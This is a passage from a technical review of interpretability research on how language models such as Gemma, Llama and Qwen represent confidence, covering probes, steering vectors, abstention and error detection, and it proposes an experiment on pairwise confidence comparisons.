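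Two random directions in a large network are also likely to be nearly perpendicular. Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017. A value below 0.04 therefore shows little more than that the probes use different weights.

Correlations between readouts are more informative because they compare values on the same questions, and in Qwen these were low too. The low correlations make it unlikely that both readouts cleanly reflect a single signal. They don't rule out a shared estimate in an earlier layer that accounts for a small part of each later signal. To find such an estimate, researchers would have to change activations in an early layer and see whether both outputs changed, then show that changes in later layers affected only one output.

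### Doubt expressed in words

Models can also convey uncertainty through phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A larger model scored how much doubt each answer conveyed. The researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the question, once over questions that drew doubtful answers and once over questions that drew assertive ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction.

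From the middle layers onward, directions from three factual datasets were similar within each model. Adding such a direction at every token made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. So one direction is enough to change how doubtful an answer sounds, though other directions might also be able to do this.

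Ji and colleagues compared the doubt expressed in a model's wording with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's repeated answers vary in meaning. In Llama, the two correlated at 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The researchers take the moderate overall correlation as a sign that models often express less doubt than they have.

Refusals probably explain part of the low figure on PopQA. Llama declined to answer 43% of those questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its wording expresses high uncertainty, but the semantic entropy is low because the answers all mean the same thing. The two measures then disagree even when the refusals are justified.

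The study does not compare the direction for doubtful wording with one for numerical ratings. If adding the wording direction also lowered the ratings, the two forms of stated confidence would share at least a late mechanism that controls how certain the model sounds, though both could still be poor guides to accuracy.

*U-Space* (2026) distinguishes expressed from unexpressed uncertainty. It derives directions for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty from the model's vocabulary by subtracting words for certainty from words for uncertainty. It then adds a separate signal that need not affect what the model says, and combines everything into one score. Because the method combines the signals, a useful score would not show that the network itself combines them.

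### Whether answers and uncertainty arise in the same parts

A different approach is to damage parts of a network and see whether its accuracy and uncertainty change together. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets, most of them tests of factual recall. They asked each question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the question's last token.

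For one set of tests, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" They then restored the original activations at one location at a time. Let $m$ be the probability of the correct first token and $p$ the probe's confidence. If both depend on the same parts of the network, each restoration should bring back the same fraction of both:

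$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose that blanking out the name lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.1 and $p$ from 0.6 to 0.2. If restoring one location raises $m$ to 0.45, half of what it lost, then $p$ should also recover half its loss and rise to 0.4. In other tests, the researchers set the output of attention or multilayer perceptron layers to zero, one layer at a time or in random groups. Across the experiments, accuracy and the probe's confidence largely responded to the same interventions. Teplica and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about recalled facts arises in the same parts of the network as the answers.

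The exceptions included a question about who owns Google Street View. Restoring the token "Google" made the probe more confident but made the correct answer, also "Google", less likely. The researchers often saw this when a question contained its own answer. The restoration tests excluded questions on which the model gave the correct answer a very low probability. Some of these were questions on which the model was confidently wrong, where a separate confidence signal would be easiest to distinguish from accuracy.

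The result is good evidence for a common dependence on recall, which is a weaker claim than that there is a shared latent confidence. If the network can't retrieve anything about Henry I, its answer will suffer, and so will any later estimate of whether the answer is right, even if a separate part of the network makes that estimate. Because the probe's output isn't something the model says, the result is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that mostly different components matter for the answer and for the written rating. Recall could supply evidence for both, and other components could turn that evidence into a number.

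### Abstention and two measures of confidence

Steering can change decisions as well as ratings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four options and a fifth that let it abstain. The researchers built a steering vector at the last token of the prompt from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. The gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining was large for 25 of these questions and small for the other 25. Without steering, the abstention rate was 28.2%. Averaged over layers 30–40, it rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

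The paper interprets this as direct evidence that confidence causes abstention. But the vector comes from the same task and partly measures how much Gemma prefers an answer over the fifth option. Adding it should reduce abstention even if it encodes only that preference.

A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the answers. Gemma always picked its most probable option in this experiment, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. The proposed cause therefore nearly restates the outcome. A more independent test would be to add a vector built from confidence ratings and check whether Gemma abstained less.

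The paper's probes give more direct evidence about a common signal. Probes of Gemma's layer 37 activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence calculated from its answer probabilities. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in stated confidence than the probability-based measure did, and 45 points more of the variation in the probability-based measure than stated confidence did. Adding either measure to the activations to predict the other increased the variation explained by less than 0.3 points.

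These figures imply that each measure explains only about 12% or 13% of the variation in the other. About a third of what the probes recover about stated confidence therefore overlaps with the probability-based measure, and the rest is separate. The paper describes both measures as partial readouts of a richer internal representation, but probes could also predict both from two unrelated signals at the same token. The results fit best with partly overlapping signals, though they concern stated confidence and answer probabilities, not pairwise comparisons.

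### Ratings and verdicts at the same token

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that two kinds of self-assessment use the same location. Gemma 3 27B first answered TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it received each question with its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying only "Y" or "N". It replied "Y" for 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones.

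Even among the incorrect answers, the earlier ratings predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.74, while the answer's token probabilities did no better than chance, at 0.48. Because all of these answers were wrong, correctness can't explain this agreement. The ratings and verdicts must share some other information, possibly including how difficult the question appears.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked at the newline after the answer, the token that also influences Gemma's ratings. A probe of its layer 30 activations predicted the verdict with an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of correctness, token probability and stated confidence. To test whether these activations play a causal role, they hid the answer from the network, which cut the verdicts' sensitivity to errors ($d'$) from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's original layer 30 activations raised it to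 0.89, recovering about 74% of the lost sensitivity.

Adding noise gave a less clear result. Replacing the newline's activations with an average hardly changed the verdicts at any layer. Replacing those at the last token of the answer reduced $d'$ to 0.82 at layer 27, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry partly interchangeable information, so the newline is sufficient for much of the verdict but not necessary. Noise at the newline did disrupt the ratings, however. The verdict prompt has far fewer instructions after the answer, which may make it easier for the network to use the answer directly.

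Ratings and verdicts thus both depend on information stored at the newline, but not necessarily on the same signal. Restoring the newline brings back everything stored there, which could include a separate signal for each. A stricter test would take the steering vector that Kumaran and colleagues found for ratings and add it at the newline in the verdict prompt. If Gemma then approved more answers, the same vector would affect both judgements.

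As with the ratings, probes could predict the verdict from the token after the newline, although restoring that token recovered nothing. Researchers train a probe's weights, so a successful probe may combine activations in a way that no later part of the network does.

Better controls on the probe can't rule out that it is reading a by-product of the network's computation. The researchers found that the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the verdicts only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.564. This rules out a simple reliance on surface features, but not on a by-product. The same caution applies to the "readout failure" that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* infers from accurate probes in small models.

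The error study reports another nearly perpendicular pair of probes. One predicted the verdict and the other predicted how often Gemma answered the question correctly in 20 attempts. The cosine similarity of their weights was 0.007. The study concludes that error detection is geometrically independent of what the model knows. The angle is weak evidence for this. A regression gives better evidence, because the newline activations helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer even after controlling for its success rate over repeated attempts.

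### An experiment on pairwise comparison

None of these studies examines activations while a model compares its confidence in two questions, but their methods would be enough to do so. Gemma 3 27B is a natural choice because researchers already know where steering changes its ratings.

The simpler version shows the model its answers, as Shrivastava and colleagues do:

1. Give the model single questions with its own answers, each followed by a newline and a request for a rating. Select correct answers with high and low ratings, matching the two groups for subject, length and how often other models get the questions right.
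2. Subtract the average newline activations of the low group from those of the high group to obtain a confidence vector $v$.
3. Add $v$ at the newline on new single questions, and record which layers and strengths raise the rating.
4. Put two answered questions in one prompt, with a newline after each answer, and ask which answer the model is more confident about. Use pairs on which it is almost evenly divided, and present them in both orders.
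5. Add $v$ at the first newline only, at the second only, and at both, and record the probabilities of the labels Q1 and Q2 each time.

The outcome to measure is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first question,

$$L=\ln\frac{P(Q1)}{P(Q2)}.$$

Let $\Delta_1$ be the change in $L$ after steering the first newline, and $\Delta_2$ the change after steering the second. Two combinations separate a change in confidence from a change in preference for a position:

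$$E=\frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}{2},\qquad B=\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}.$$

If the model subtracts one latent confidence from the other, and steering raises the value at the chosen newline by $\delta$, then $\Delta_1=\delta$ and $\Delta_2=-\delta$, so $E=\delta$ and $B=0$. If steering only makes the model more likely to output Q1, both changes are positive, and $E$ is near zero but $B$ is not.

If two questions have latent values of 1.0 and 1.2, the model chooses the first about 45% of the time without steering. Raising the first question's value by 1 increases this to 69%, and raising the second's instead reduces it to 23%. Raising both by the same amount leaves it at 45%.

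The two effects may differ in size even if the hypothesis is true. The network processes the second question after the first, so a change at the first newline can also alter how it evaluates the second question. Blocking the second question's tokens from attending to the first newline would show how much this contributes to the difference.

#### Controls

The experiment needs a check that $v$ still raises confidence ratings in a longer prompt. Researchers could show both questions but ask the model to rate only the first answer. If $v$ no longer raises that rating, its failure to change the choice would not be evidence for or against a shared signal. Researchers could also steer the token after each newline as a control for position, because steering there had no effect on Gemma's ratings.

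What the vector encodes is harder to control. Questions with high and low confidence ratings may also differ in topic familiarity or apparent difficulty, and a vector that encodes either could change choices without representing the model's own confidence. Matching the groups in the first step reduces this risk. Researchers could also build a second vector from questions that other models tend to answer correctly or incorrectly, holding the model's own ratings constant, and compare its effects with those of the first. Random vectors of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the choice.

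Another control is to change what the model is asked to compare. If it has to say which question is longer, adding $v$ should make no difference. If it has to say which answer it is less sure of, adding $v$ should make it choose the steered question less often. A vector that makes a question more noticeable in general would fail both tests.

#### Without the answers

For Steyvers and colleagues' version of the task, researchers would have to take the vector from the newline after the question, in single-question prompts that ask for a rating before an answer. Miao and Ungar's rating-only prompt would suit this if the notes about caution were removed. Their steering method would also need to change, because they added the vector at the tokens the model generates, which do not belong to either question in a pair.

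The activations before Gemma's answer had little effect on its ratings, so for trivia there may be no suitable confidence value at that newline. This would show up in step 3, where the vector would fail to change even the ratings of single questions. Multiple-choice questions may work better.

Running both versions could also help explain the lack of transfer between the two tasks. If $v$ changed choices only when the answers were visible, ratings and comparisons could share a signal that is unavailable in the comparisons used by Steyvers and colleagues. If $v$ changed ratings but neither kind of choice in the same prompts, timing would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of transfer.

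#### What each account predicts

Researchers should also run the test in reverse. They could subtract the activations at the newlines of rejected questions from the activations at the newlines of chosen ones, add the resulting vector to the model's activations on single-question prompts, and measure the ratings.

| Account | Rating vector added to one question in a pair | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
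| One latent confidence | The model chooses that question more often, at the layers and strengths that raise its rating | A vector from choices also raises ratings |
| Separate signals from common evidence | Ratings change but choices do not | Changing the evidence in earlier layers affects both |
| Partly overlapping signals | Choices change, but less than with a vector from choices | The effect varies with topic or with whether answers are visible |
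| Surface cues | Choices do not change | Vectors for length or fame of the subject do change choices |

A positive result in both directions, with the controls for difficulty and wording in place, would be much better evidence for a causal link than any similarity between probes. A negative result would be harder to interpret because the last token of the answer partly duplicates the newline's role in Gemma's verdicts, so the network might compute its confidence from that token instead of the steered newline. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with both tokens steered before concluding that the signals are separate.

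Steyvers and colleagues propose that joint training creates partially shared representations, which the experiment could also test. They can't examine GPT-4.1-mini's activations, but the weights of Llama 3.1 70B are public, so researchers could train rating-only, comparison-only and joint versions of it and run the experiment on each. If the proposal is right, a rating vector should change choices more in the joint version than in the other two, after adjusting for how strongly it changes the ratings in each.
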